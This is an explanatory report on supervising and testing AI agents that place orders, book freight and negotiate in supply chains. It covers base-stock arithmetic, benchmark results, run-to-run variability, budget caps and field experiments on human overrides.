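# Human oversight and explainable decisions in AI-run supply chains

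## Which supply-chain decisions software now makes

A supply chain is the network of suppliers, factories, warehouses, carriers and shops that brings a product to its buyer. Running one requires many small, repeated decisions. Companies have long used software to prepare these decisions, and some now also let it carry them out by sending orders, booking ships or agreeing payment terms, sometimes without a person approving each action. An agent here means software that acts as well as recommends. Many newer agents run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can read instructions and data and produce reasoning, answers or actions. A company that hands decisions to agents needs someone to supervise them and a way to find out afterwards why they acted as they did.

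The decisions fall into three groups. Procurement covers what to buy, from whom and on what terms. For example, a retailer may offer a supplier of shopping trolleys a longer notice period in return for a later payment date. Logistics covers how goods move, such as which carrier takes a container across an ocean and whether to favour the cheapest sailing or the fastest. Inventory covers how much stock to hold and where. The typical inventory decision is the replenishment order, which restocks an item and is also the easiest decision to write out in full.

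### A replenishment order, worked through

In this example, a shop reviews its stock of one product every week. Customers buy 100 units a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so demand falls between 80 and 120 in about two weeks out of three. Each unit sold earns a margin of 4, and each unit left at the end of a week costs 1 to hold. The lead time, from placing an order to receiving the goods, is two weeks.

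Goods the shop orders today arrive in two weeks. It can next order a week from now, and those goods arrive three weeks from today. Today's order, plus the stock on hand or on its way, therefore has to cover three weeks of demand, or 300 units on average. Weeks of high and low demand partly cancel out, so the standard deviation over three weeks is 20 × √3, or about 34.6, rather than 60.

The shop then has to decide how far to lean towards overstocking. The critical fractile settles this. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, define it as the margin divided by the sum of margin and holding cost, here 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The shop should aim to have enough stock in 80% of cases. If demand follows the bell-shaped normal curve, 80% of outcomes lie below a point 0.8416 standard deviations above the average, and that multiplier is the safety factor. The target for stock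 on hand plus stock on order, known as the base-stock level, follows:

300 + 0.8416 × 20 × √3 = 329

With 250 units on hand or on order, the system orders the difference, 79.

The formula is strictly correct only if the lead time is certain, one week's demand does not affect the next week's, and customers wait for out-of-stock goods, at a cost to the shop of 4 per unit per week. Baek and colleagues assume instead that an unserved customer is a lost sale, which they describe as the norm in practice. Optimising orders for even a single product is then notoriously hard, so researchers use approximations, and Baek and colleagues chose one that caps the order. 79 is therefore a sensible answer, but a planner could defend a somewhat different one.

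How much the answer depends on its inputs is easy to see by changing them one at a time.

| Change to one input | Base-stock level | Order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 329 | 79 |
| Average weekly demand is 110 | 359 | 109 |
| Standard deviation is 40 | 358 | 108 |
| Lead time is 3 weeks | 434 | 184 |
| Margin is 1 | 300 | 50 |

One extra week of lead time more than doubles the order. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether an order of 184 is the right response to a delayed ship or the result of a typing error in the supplier file.

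### Rules, forecasts, optimisers and LLM agents

The software behind such an order may be of several kinds, and they differ in how much of their working a person can read.

A fixed rule is an instruction that somebody wrote in advance, such as "when stock on hand and on order falls below 200, order 100." A person can read the whole rule, but the reason for choosing 200 may be lost if the author never wrote it down.

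A forecasting model produces the 100 and the 20 in the example. It estimates demand from past sales, prices, the calendar and perhaps the weather, but does not place orders. If the model is a plain average of the last ten weeks, a planner can redo the calculation on paper. If it is a neural network with millions of fitted weights, the planner can see the inputs and outputs and compare the forecast with later sales, but cannot understand the forecast by reading the weights.

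An optimiser turns estimates into a decision by searching for the order or plan that scores best on a stated objective within stated limits. The base-stock formula is a very small optimiser, and a person can follow every step. When an optimiser assigns thousands of containers to dozens of ships, a person can still read the costs, limits and results, and check that the plan respects the limits. But nobody can follow the search by hand or easily explain why a particular container went on a particular ship.

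An LLM agent works from text as well as numbers. It can read a supplier's email about a strike, a product description and a date, and produce an order with a paragraph of reasoning. That paragraph may not name what actually drove the order, and the agent's weights are as unreadable as those of any neural network, even though its use of ordinary language can make it look like the most legible of these systems. Running the agent again may not show what drove the order either, because the same prompt can lead to different decisions. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) examines this problem in a simulated supply chain.

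Real systems mix these kinds, and how a company combines them determines what a planner can check. Baek and colleagues combined a formula and an LLM in two ways. In one, the formula recommends an order, which the LLM may overrule. In the other, the LLM estimates uncertain quantities, such as demand, and the formula calculates the order from them. A planner who doubts an order from the second arrangement can find the estimate and redo the arithmetic, whereas in the first the final step is the LLM's judgement, written in prose.

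### Human control and human oversight

Human control means that a person makes or approves each decision, while human oversight means that the software decides and a person supervises it, sets its direction and can step in. Baek and colleagues took this distinction from the operations researchers Boute and Van Mieghem (2021) and used it to design two versions of an ordering game. In the control version, players read the software's proposed order and the LLM's reasoning, then typed in the final order. In the oversight version, the software placed the orders, and the game paused every four periods so that players could give it strategic guidance if they wished.

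Under human control, the shop's planner sees the software's suggested order of 79 and either accepts it or overrides it, for example by typing 100. With human oversight, the software sends the order straight to the supplier, while the planner sets the margin and holding cost it uses, checks how often the shelf is empty, and can switch the software off.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a finer distinction. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The first role is human control and the other two are oversight, though those two differ a good deal in how soon anyone would notice a bad order. The work discusses all three as human oversight, so a rule that requires "oversight" may or may not require approval of each decision,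 depending on its wording.

### How much authority companies delegate in 2026

Most of the large figures quoted about AI in supply chains don't measure how much authority companies delegate to software. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the chip maker Nvidia in which 82% of companies planned to spend more on AI supply-chain tools in the next fiscal year. Nvidia profits from such spending, and companies that plan to buy a tool may or may not let it act alone. The consultancy Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply-chain leaders in November 2025 and found that 17% were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes, while the other 83% were applying AI to particular uses or scaling it up gradually. Gartner's analyst Caleb Thomson added that even among leading organisations with good returns on AI, few had really embedded it in their core operations. These findings are more relevant to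 delegated authority, but the survey still counts plans for redesign rather than decisions that software makes without approval.

In March, the consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2031 companies will resolve 60% of supply-chain disruptions without human intervention. It also advised that companies should restrict full automation to low-risk decisions for now, because the technology is immature and there are gaps in the data. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) cites another Gartner forecast, that spending on supply-chain software with agent capabilities will grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030. Metzger works for SAP, which sells supply-chain software. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) includes a third forecast, that half of all companies will use AI tools to help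 negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. Such tools would include one that drafts an email for a buyer.

**Supplier negotiation.** Among deployed systems, Walmart's negotiating chatbot has the fullest public record. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and around a fifth of them had signed standard terms without negotiation because a buyer's time would have cost more than the company stood to gain. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes how the company addressed this. DeWitt revived the project inside Walmart International, so the article is in part the company's own account. In January 2021 Walmart began a three-month pilot in Canada with 89 suppliers and a chatbot from Pactum. To keep the risk low, it chose goods not for resale, such as carts and fleet services. Buyers picked the suppliers and wrote the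 scenarios behind the chatbot's scripts. The company had to define in advance what it would concede, for example 30, 60 or 90 days' notice of termination in exchange for better payment terms, and its lawyers checked the script and the resulting contract.

The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, in 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved. *Chatbot Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, also reports an agreement rate of 68% and savings of 3% by late 2022. The pilot had no comparison group of human buyers, so the savings do not show that the software bargains better than a person. Many of these suppliers would otherwise have had no negotiation at all. Walmart gave the chatbot real but narrow authority to make deals. People set the limits of every deal beforehand, but Van Hoek and his co-authors mention no buyer approving each one.

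Accounts differ on how far Walmart has gone since. Revilla and Saenz report that its software negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. *Negotiating with a robot*, from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, reports that Walmart uses the system for shopping carts and office supplies but not for the products on its shelves. The accounts may describe different dates, since by 2022 Walmart was already using the chatbot for transport rates and "some goods for resale".

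Claims about these systems also become exaggerated as they are repeated. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) says Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone all run AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. But Revilla and Saenz class the systems at Maersk and Vodafone as semi-autonomous, and at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement, which can still be binding. Pactum advertises that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. The nearest figure in the 2022 article is 83%, the share of suppliers with successful negotiations who found the system easy to use. Several suppliers in that pilot would still have liked to meet face to face.

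**Logistics.** The freight forwarder Flexport (2026) announced a fleet of AI agents in February and spoke of turning its platform into an "automation and execution engine". Its product page, *AI agents that automate customs, cut costs, and remove friction*, describes more limited authority. The agent that looks for wasted container space makes recommendations that the customer must approve. The routing guide acts by itself on every shipment, but it applies carrier and allocation rules that the customer has entered. In The Loadstar's *Flexport-Freightmate case tests ownership of AI freight data and workflows*, Flexport's chief executive, Ryan Petersen, says that the company's own staff still solve problems on the ground from more than 40 offices. CallSphere, a software vendor's blog, claims that Flexport has a "FlexAgent" that runs the entire life of a shipment and that Maersk has agents that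 route 35% of its container fleet. Flexport's page does not mention a FlexAgent, and the Maersk figure should not be relied on unless it can be traced to Maersk.

The clearest example of a logistics product that can act without human approval is the ocean freight booking software FourKites announced in May 2026. According to Material Handling & Logistics' *Ocean Freight Booking Platform*, the software compares carriers on price, speed and reliability, and gives a rationale for each recommendation. An administrator can set thresholds within which bookings go through automatically. This is the vendor's description of what the product can do, and it does not include how many customers have turned the feature on or how wide they have set the thresholds.

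**Inventory.** Algorithms still usually recommend inventory decisions and human experts make them, according to Baek and colleagues. Walmart has gone further in at least one respect. The company says its Self-Healing Inventory system detects overstock and automatically sends goods to the stores that need them (Walmart, July 2025). It credits the system with saving more than $55 million, a figure published without outside verification. The tools Walmart calls "agentic" in the same statement do less. They answer staff questions about which items arrived short and recommend next steps.

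Two months earlier, in a July 2025 statement on its agent strategy, Walmart (2025) wrote that many of its assistants were well on their way to becoming fully autonomous. On a 2026 page, it wrote that many had become "assistive agents" and were on a clear path to greater autonomy, so they were not yet fully autonomous. It also wrote there that agents decide where inventory is held, but gave no detail on limits or approvals. Walmart did not mention supplier negotiation in either document, so the report of unapproved deals on shelf goods relies on Revilla and Saenz.

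People who sell and buy these systems largely agree on which decisions still need a person. David Vallejo of SAP told TechTarget that businesses can let software run "lights out" on many lower-impact decisions, but still want a person to approve those that involve several companies and affect promises to customers. He thinks the technology is ahead of customers' trust, a view one would expect from a vendor. Josh Medow, who runs the medical shipping company Mercury, does not plan to let AI handle delayed flights alone in the near future, because fixing a single delay from Boston to London can mean finding another carrier, weighing the options for the customer, and warning both the customs broker and the recipient.

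### Speed and scale against accountability

The case for delegating decisions to software rests largely on volume and speed. A retailer with 50 shops and 20,000 products in each would make a million replenishment decisions a week if it reviewed every product weekly. At one minute each, these would take about 16,700 hours, the full working week of more than 400 planners, and most of the orders would be unremarkable. Walmart's chatbot could run 2,000 negotiations at once. Gieger and Metzger argue that when a port closes, agents can detect the problem, choose a response and carry it out in minutes, a process that once took days.

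Gieger and Metzger warn that a badly governed system makes wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale, and that companies with similar data and software could all rush to the same suppliers and ships. Revilla and Saenz note that the company, not the software, is responsible when a decision goes wrong. Its managers will have to explain the decision to a supplier, a customer or an auditor, so they need decisions that people can inspect.

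*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates keeping a person in the loop for every decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and adds that reviewers start rubber-stamping when volume is heavy. A planner with one minute per order can see that the system proposes 184 units, but needs longer to find out whether the supplier's lead time really went from two weeks to three.

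## Testing an agent before giving it authority

A company can learn a lot about an ordering agent before letting it send anything to a supplier. The cheapest test is to replay past data. The company can then simulate the wider supply chain, repeat an identical run many times, deliberately introduce faults into the data, and try the agent on live information while the existing process still places the orders. Each step can expose failures that the earlier ones miss. Repetition is especially important for LLM agents because one good run does not guarantee that the next will be good.

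### Replaying past demand

In a replay, the tester shows the agent only what a planner knew in some past week and records the agent's order. The tester then calculates the resulting stock from the demand that followed and moves on to the next week. A year of sales gives the shop from the earlier example 52 decisions to examine. The tester also runs the base-stock formula over the same weeks, because the agent's profit means little unless it is compared with that of the method it would replace.

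InventoryBench, which Baek and colleagues published in February 2026, contains 1,320 tests built this way. For demand, 600 use the weekly sales of 200 H&M fashion products in 2019. The other 720 use artificial demand that stays steady, drifts, jumps or follows some other set pattern. Goods arrive at once, after four periods, or after an uncertain time. When the time is uncertain, an order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive. The critical fractile is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95.

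The score is profit divided by the margin on all demand, which is what a company would earn if it served every customer and had no units left over. No real method can reach 1. The results below are for Google's Gemini 3 Flash in four arrangements. The two right-hand columns cover only artificial demand and leave out the uncertain lead times.

| Who decides | All 1,320 tests | Uncertain lead time | Steady demand | Rising demand |
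|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 | 0.802 | 0.626 |
| LLM alone | 0.494 | 0.353 | 0.653 | 0.749 |
| Formula recommends, LLM decides | 0.538 | 0.385 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| LLM estimates, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.218 | 0.780 | 0.791 |

The LLM has the best overall score when it makes the final decision with a recommendation from the formula, but the formula alone does better when demand is steady. When lead times are fixed, the best arrangement on average is for the LLM to forecast and the formula to do the calculations. The LLM's overall lead as final decision-maker comes from the tests in which orders go missing.

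The formula fails there because it counts lost orders as stock still on its way. In one test with an H&M strap top, it recommended ordering nothing because its records showed 936 units in the pipeline. The LLM treated several long-overdue shipments as lost, which reduced the pipeline to 390 units, and ordered 210. The formula also gives old and new demand equal weight, so it is slow to follow a trend.

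The LLM has nearly the opposite weaknesses. In a test with steady demand of about 100 a week, one week brought 145, which is high but unremarkable for a standard deviation of 25. Gemini treated this as a shift to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Demand in the following weeks was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. The LLM also loses track of goods in transit when the lead time is long. With steady demand, a four-period lead time and a critical fractile of 0.5, the LLM alone scored 0.015 and the formula scored 0.519.

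A third weakness, which would be easy to miss in a total, is that the LLM alone overstocked by about the same amount whatever the costs were. A company should hold more stock as the critical fractile rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The formula had stock left over in 47% of periods at the low setting and 60% at the high one, while the LLM alone went from 74% to 76%. A company that tested the LLM only on high-margin goods would therefore overestimate its performance.

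It is uncertain how much of this carries over to another model, so a buyer has to run the test on the model that will place the orders. With Grok 4.1 Fast, the same arrangement scored highest, at 0.514. With GPT-5 Mini, the three arrangements that involve an LLM scored between 0.458 and 0.461, hardly above the formula, and Baek and colleagues suspect that this model tends to ignore the recommendation. All three models tested are lighter versions from their makers' ranges, and stronger models were available by late 2026.

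Baek and colleagues score every loss as zero so that a few disasters do not dominate the average. An agent that loses many times the possible revenue therefore gets the same score as one that breaks even. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a company deciding whether to give an agent authority should count losses in full in its own test and examine the worst ones individually.

Replay has limits that better scoring will not remove. Suppliers and competing buyers in a replay do not react to the agent's orders. Sales records also understate demand when a product is out of stock. Baek and colleagues assumed that sales equalled demand, and they kept only products that sold in at least 50 of the 52 weeks at fairly stable prices, which removes most shortages and promotions. They also gave the LLM the real dates, and the training text of a later model may include something about how 2019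 turned out. Recent weeks from a company's own records are safer for that reason.

### Simulating a whole supply chain

A simulation shows the consequences of the agent's orders. The usual test bed is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that Jay Forrester of MIT developed in the 1950s to explain swings in production. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a four-stage chain, and every week each stage orders from the next one up. The players cannot talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and orders and shipments take time to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs 0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00.

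Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. That one increase is enough to cause the bullwhip effect. The retailer orders a little extra, the wholesaler reads the larger order as a surge in demand and adds more, and the swing in orders is large by the time it reaches the factory.

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put an LLM agent at each stage of a supply chain game and compared the total cost with that of Georgia Tech students who had played it. Their first account reported a saving of up to 67%. Their fuller study, from May 2026 and since revised, raises this to 80%, using a small Qwen model with two aids. A central program shared each week's customer purchases with every stage, and a budget cap limited each agent's spending. With neither aid, the same model's costs were 77% lower than the students', and GPT-5 mini's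 were 33% lower. The study's main text names the small model as Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix lists the matching costs under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it isn't clear which model produced the 80% figure.

The student benchmark rests on only 12 team results over 20 weeks, because the more than 100 undergraduates played in teams of four to eight. The researchers dropped one team whose cost reached 208,920. The other eleven averaged 3,207, but four very bad games pulled that average up, and the median was 1,735. GPT-5 mini without aids averaged 2,142, a third below the student average, yet seven of the eleven teams did better. The best team's cost was 695.5, close to the 652 of the best Qwen set-up. The agents clearly outperform the average of a class that is learning how the bullwhip effect works, but the experiment did not test whether they outperform a planner with ten years in the job.

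Small changes in the set-up changed the results substantially. Telling each agent the current week's customer demand cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility cut costs by 69% for the weak GPT-4o mini, but the stronger models did worse with this extra information than with the demand figure alone. Long and colleagues advise companies to test which data they give an agent instead of assuming that more is better.

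The wording of an agent's prompt also affects its performance, perhaps more than the researchers acknowledge. When they replaced the instruction to minimise total costs with a more specific one about backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 44%. They call the effect negligible for the more advanced models, but in their appendix GPT-5 mini's cost rises from 2,142 to 2,620 and Qwen's from 728 to 1,236. If a company edits an agent's prompt after testing it, the earlier results may no longer hold.

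Cost alone is a poor measure of an agent's performance in such a test. *AIM-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for LLM inventory managers, also records how often stock runs out and how quickly it turns over, and it measures the bullwhip effect as the ratio of demand variability between neighbouring stages. An agent could keep its own costs low by sending erratic orders to its suppliers, which would show up in this ratio.

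### Repeating the same run

All the percentages above compare averages, but the spread around the average may matter more to a company about to delegate authority. The researchers therefore ran each set-up 30 times over 25 weeks, with the same customer demand, prompts and rules. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model, without aids | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
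|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, even though the conditions were the same. A company that tested it only once might have seen that run or a good one. The smallest model had the lowest and most consistent costs, which suggests that general ability is a poor guide to how an agent will place orders.

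Thirty runs are also a small sample. Even if an agent completes all 30 without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be just under 10%, because an agent that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. To lower the highest plausible rate to 1%, the tester needs about 300 clean runs, which require little more than computing time in a simulation.

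The researchers found that the inconsistency grows as it moves through the chain, and they call this the agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect compares how much orders vary from week to week within a single game. The agent bullwhip holds the week fixed and compares how much the order varies from run to run:

ratio = (variance across runs of this stage's order) / (variance across runs of the order from the stage below)

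A ratio above 1 means the upper stage is less predictable than the stage it supplies. In the tests with Qwen, the retailer's orders in week 15 were almost the same in every run, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The spread also widened over time within a single stage. An unusual early order changes the stock and backlog, which affect every later decision.

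*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports more favourable results for LLM teams. In its simulations, their order variance was much lower than in studies with people, although they still produced a clear bullwhip effect even when demand was transparent. The two results are compatible because an LLM team's orders can swing less than a human team's in each game and still follow a different pattern every time the game is run.

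### Separating the agent's variation from the market's

In live operation, demand changes at the same time as the agent's behaviour does, and a planner who sees orders jump about cannot tell which is responsible. The law of total variance separates the two. Write *q* for an order and *D* for the demand history behind it:

Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)]

The first term measures variation caused by demand, which is how much the agent's average order differs from one demand history to another. The second term measures variation caused by the agent, which is how much its order varies when it is given the same demand history repeatedly, averaged over all the histories.

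Suppose the shop's agent faces a quiet month or a busy one, with equal probability. After either kind of month, it places one of two orders, each in half of the runs.

| Demand history | Orders in repeated runs | Average order | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 70 or 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Busy | 100 or 140 | 120 | 400 |

The averages, 80 and 120, each lie 20 from their midpoint, so demand contributes a variance of 20² = 400. The agent contributes the average of 100 and 400, which is 250. The total is 650, which matches the variance calculated directly from the four orders. Nearly two-fifths of the variation therefore comes from the agent rather than from customer demand.

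A tester has to run each history repeatedly to see how the agent behaves, because its orders vary between runs. A single run of each history might produce orders of 90 and 100, which suggest that the agent is steady, or 70 and 140, which suggest that it overreacts to demand. If the wholesaler's agent responds to the quiet month by ordering 60 in half of the runs and 100 in the rest, the variance of its orders is 400, compared with the shop's 100, which gives an agent bullwhip ratio of 4.

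The researchers also held customer demand at 4 cases in every week of every run, to rule out demand as a cause of variation in orders. A sensible agent would soon settle on ordering 4. The orders still varied, modestly at the retailer and widely further up the supply chain.

### Why majority votes did not help

Large differences between runs, including extreme orders, remained even when the researchers sampled the model 10 times for each order, and then 100 times, and used the most common answer. Using the median instead gave similar results.

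Voting across repeated samples works when a model has a sound method and makes only occasional errors. These models lacked a stable method. They overreacted to backlogs or ignored goods already on the way, and a hundred samples can all contain the same mistake. Voting also helps little when a model's answers are evenly split. If half of them are 8 cases and half are 20, the winner of a vote among 100 is nearly random and may change on the next run.

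What survives the vote then grows. The study includes a simplified model in which each stage orders up to a target, the target covers *θ* weeks of forecast demand, and the forecast gives weight *λ* to the latest order received. Lead times are fixed, and for the sake of the algebra orders may be negative. Each stage then multiplies the variance that reaches it by at least

Γ = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*² / (2 − *λ*)

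With a target of three weeks' demand and a weight of 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If the agent's inconsistency adds a variance of 1 to the target at every stage, the retailer's orders have a variance of at least 2, because an unjustified extra case this week means one case fewer next week. The lower bounds for the wholesaler, distributor and factory are about 7, 21 and 56. If voting removed nine-tenths of the added variance at every stage, the factory's bound would still be 5.6, nearly three times the retailer's bound without voting. Real chains do not follow this algebra exactly, but it explains why a remedy that looks adequate at one stage can fail across the whole chain.

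### Budget caps and training

Two measures did reduce the instability. One was a hard limit, enforced by other software, that kept each agent's spending over the whole game to at most twice total customer demand. An agent that overreacts to a stockout then cannot place an enormous order and send a false signal of demand to the stages above it. The cap helped Llama 4 Maverick most, cutting its average cost by 41% in Long and colleagues' 20-week games. It cut costs by 39% for GPT-4o mini and a quarter for GPT-5 mini, but by only 3% for Qwen, which had already been doing well.

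Over 25 weeks, the cap helped Qwen more, mainly in its bad runs. Qwen's average cost fell by 22%, the cost of its worst run fell by 45%, and the coefficient of variation of its costs fell from 26% to 12%. This is a strong result for a measure that requires no access to the model's weights. The cap also works with closed models such as OpenAI's, which a customer cannot retrain in this way.

Setting the cap is harder in practice than in the simulation. The researchers knew in advance that customers in the 25-week game would ask for 184 cases in total, whereas a real shop would have to forecast demand. A cap of 150 on the shop's weekly order would stop a panic order of 1,000, but it would also stop the order of 184 that a genuine one-week delay justifies. The researchers acknowledge that a loose cap gives little protection and a tight one prevents a proper response to real shocks. Their experiment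 did not include a sudden, lasting rise in demand beyond what the cap allowed, so a company should add one to its own test.

The second measure was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to the results of its actions. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, runs a group of games with the current model. It scores each order by the costs that follow it, compares that score with those from the same stage and week in the other games, and makes the better orders more likely. One shared model learned from all four stages. After training, each stage ran its own copy, which received data on only that stage's stock and orders.

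| Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks | Mean cost | Worst run | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no cap | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Trained on all stages, no cap | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Training produced the lowest costs, but the cap alone made the runs about as consistent as training did. Adding a cap to the trained model helped only slightly more. The model was trained on random demand that averaged between 5 and 20 cases a week and tested on the standard step from 4 to 8, so it had not simply memorised the answer. However, training and testing used the same game, with the same costs and the same kind of delays.

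Training each stage separately on its own costs was worse than no training, with widely varying results and extreme orders late in the game. This is a problem for most companies, which control one stage of a chain and do not see the costs of the others. They could train on a simulated chain instead, but the agent would be only as good as the simulation's assumptions about suppliers and customers.

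### Injecting faults

Ordinary demand, past or simulated, may never include the problem that causes the most expensive mistake, so a tester can add it deliberately. Before running the agent, the tester changes one thing and works out what a competent planner would do, then compares the agent's decision with that.

The shop's lead time is two weeks, and the right order is 79. If somebody types 20 instead of 2, the target has to cover 21 weeks and the base-stock formula gives an order of 1,927. The formula can't detect the error, but an agent that reads the supplier file might, and the test shows whether it does. Because an agent could pass this test by rejecting every surprising number, the tester should also run a case with a real delay, from two weeks to three, in which the right order is 184.

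The lost orders in InventoryBench are faults of this kind, and they produced the largest differences between the arrangements. But Baek and colleagues had told the LLM in its instructions that orders might never arrive, that the formula could not detect this, and that the LLM should overrule the recommendation when it found lost shipments. The scores therefore measure how well a model finds a fault it has been told to look for. Even with the warning, the LLM sometimes missed the losses and followed the formula. A stricter test would include faults that the prompt does not mention.

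Some faults come from the agent itself. In Long and colleagues' trials, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed to state their decision in the required format in more than a quarter of cases. A planner would have understood the answer, but an ordering system needs a number in a fixed place. The tester needs to know whether the system then orders nothing, repeats last week's order or alerts someone. Other faults worth testing are a duplicate delivery notice, a missing day of sales, a price in the wrong currency and a supplier's email that contradicts the database.

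Fault injection tests an agent only against the faults its testers thought of. The company's past incidents are a good place to start, but an LLM agent can fail in ways the old software never did.

### Letting the test run long enough

Some failures build up over time. In the Beer Game, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 2,142 over 20 weeks and 3,927 over 25, so the last five weeks seem to account for nearly half of the total. The student teams also did worse late in the game. A company that stopped its simulation at week 20 would have greatly overestimated both.

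Memory is another reason for long tests. The agent in InventoryBench writes short notes about lasting changes and reads them before each order, but it does not carry a full record of its work from one period to the next. After mistaking that one week of 145 for a lasting rise in demand, Gemini recorded the mistake in its notes. Three weeks later it had revised the note to an average of 113, still above the true 100, and it kept finding patterns in noise. A wrong note like this can influence orders long after the agent has lost the data that prompted it.

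Running a business depends more on earlier choices than placing one kind of order does, because those choices affect pricing, purchasing and cash. Baek and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a test that Backlund and Petersson published in 2025 to measure whether autonomous agents remain coherent over long periods. For a replenishment agent, the practical equivalent is a simulation that runs at least as long as the company intends to leave the agent unsupervised, without resetting its notes or accumulated stock.

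### Running alongside the existing process

In the last step, the agent receives live data and produces orders, but these are saved to a file while the planner or the old software continues to supply the shop. This reveals practical problems that don't show up in prepared data, such as a sales feed that arrives after the ordering deadline or a product whose code has changed. It also produces a list of cases where the agent's orders differ from the actual ones, and the planner can investigate each while the facts are fresh.

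The list of the agent's proposals is easy to misread because the agent is responding to stock levels set by somebody else's orders. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes a three-week lead time and aims for 434 units, while the planner aims for the correct 329. With 250 units on hand or on order, the agent proposes 184 and the planner orders 79. Customers buy 100. The next week, the shop has 229 units on hand or on order, so the agent proposes 205, and it does so again the week after if demand stays the same. Its proposals total 594 units in three weeks. If the agent had been in charge, it would have ordered 184 units once and then 100 a week, for a total of 384. The shop would have had a constant excess of 105 units, but the list makes it look as if the excess would have kept growing.

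A trial can keep a second, simulated stock account that tracks how the agent's own orders would have met real demand. Suppliers are still responding to the planner's orders, however, so the trial cannot show how they would react to the agent's, or whether swings in orders would build up along the chain. A rare failure may also not appear in a few months of weekly orders.

A company can learn the rest only by giving the agent real authority, which it can grant in small amounts. Long and colleagues recommend pilots in a bounded setting with clear limits on what the agent may do. For companies that have a digital twin, a running simulation of their own supply chain, they also recommend testing the agent there. The shop might start with a few cheap, durable products from a single supplier, where a mistaken order of 184 would take up shelf space for a few weeks and do little other harm.

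## Finding out what people add to automated decisions

Companies that let software place orders or choose products usually allow someone to change the result. Ordinary records rarely show whether these overrides help, because once a planner has changed an order from 79 to 100, nobody sees what would have happened with 79. Researchers test overrides by carrying out some and ignoring others. Two such experiments with car parts gave opposite results.

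### Two experiments with car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report on a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's tool forecast demand for each product in each shop from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged poor performers for removal. Buyers could veto removals, and according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), they vetoed more than half. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, some shops followed the vetoes, while a random selection of other shops removed the products anyway.

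Following the buyers' vetoes reduced overall profitability by 5.77%. For products in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market, they raised it by more than 23%. But the buyers lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The researchers think the buyers had information about new parts that was unavailable to the tool. A new part has no sales history to forecast from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturer, so a supplier such as Bosch sees the early demand before the retailer does. Buyers said in interviews that they often talk to suppliers about demand like this.

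In the later experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain adjusted the demand forecast instead of the final decision, and an inventory algorithm then used the adjusted forecast. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products, 96 suppliers and 24 merchants, according to their web appendix. The products whose forecasts merchants could adjust were similar in margin, stock and supplier size to those left to the algorithm.

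### Whether the point of intervention explains the difference

People may add more by changing the inputs than by overriding the final decision. A buyer who hears that a part is selling well knows something useful about demand, but is less likely to be better than software at working out whether that demand justifies shelf space in each of several hundred shops. If the buyer changes the forecast, the software can use that knowledge in its calculation, whereas a veto discards both the forecast and the calculation.

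The share of new products does not explain the better result. Only 521 products in the later experiment, about 3%, were in their growth stage. Merchants' changes also raised profit on established products with high gross margins, although vetoes on mature products had lost money in the earlier trial.

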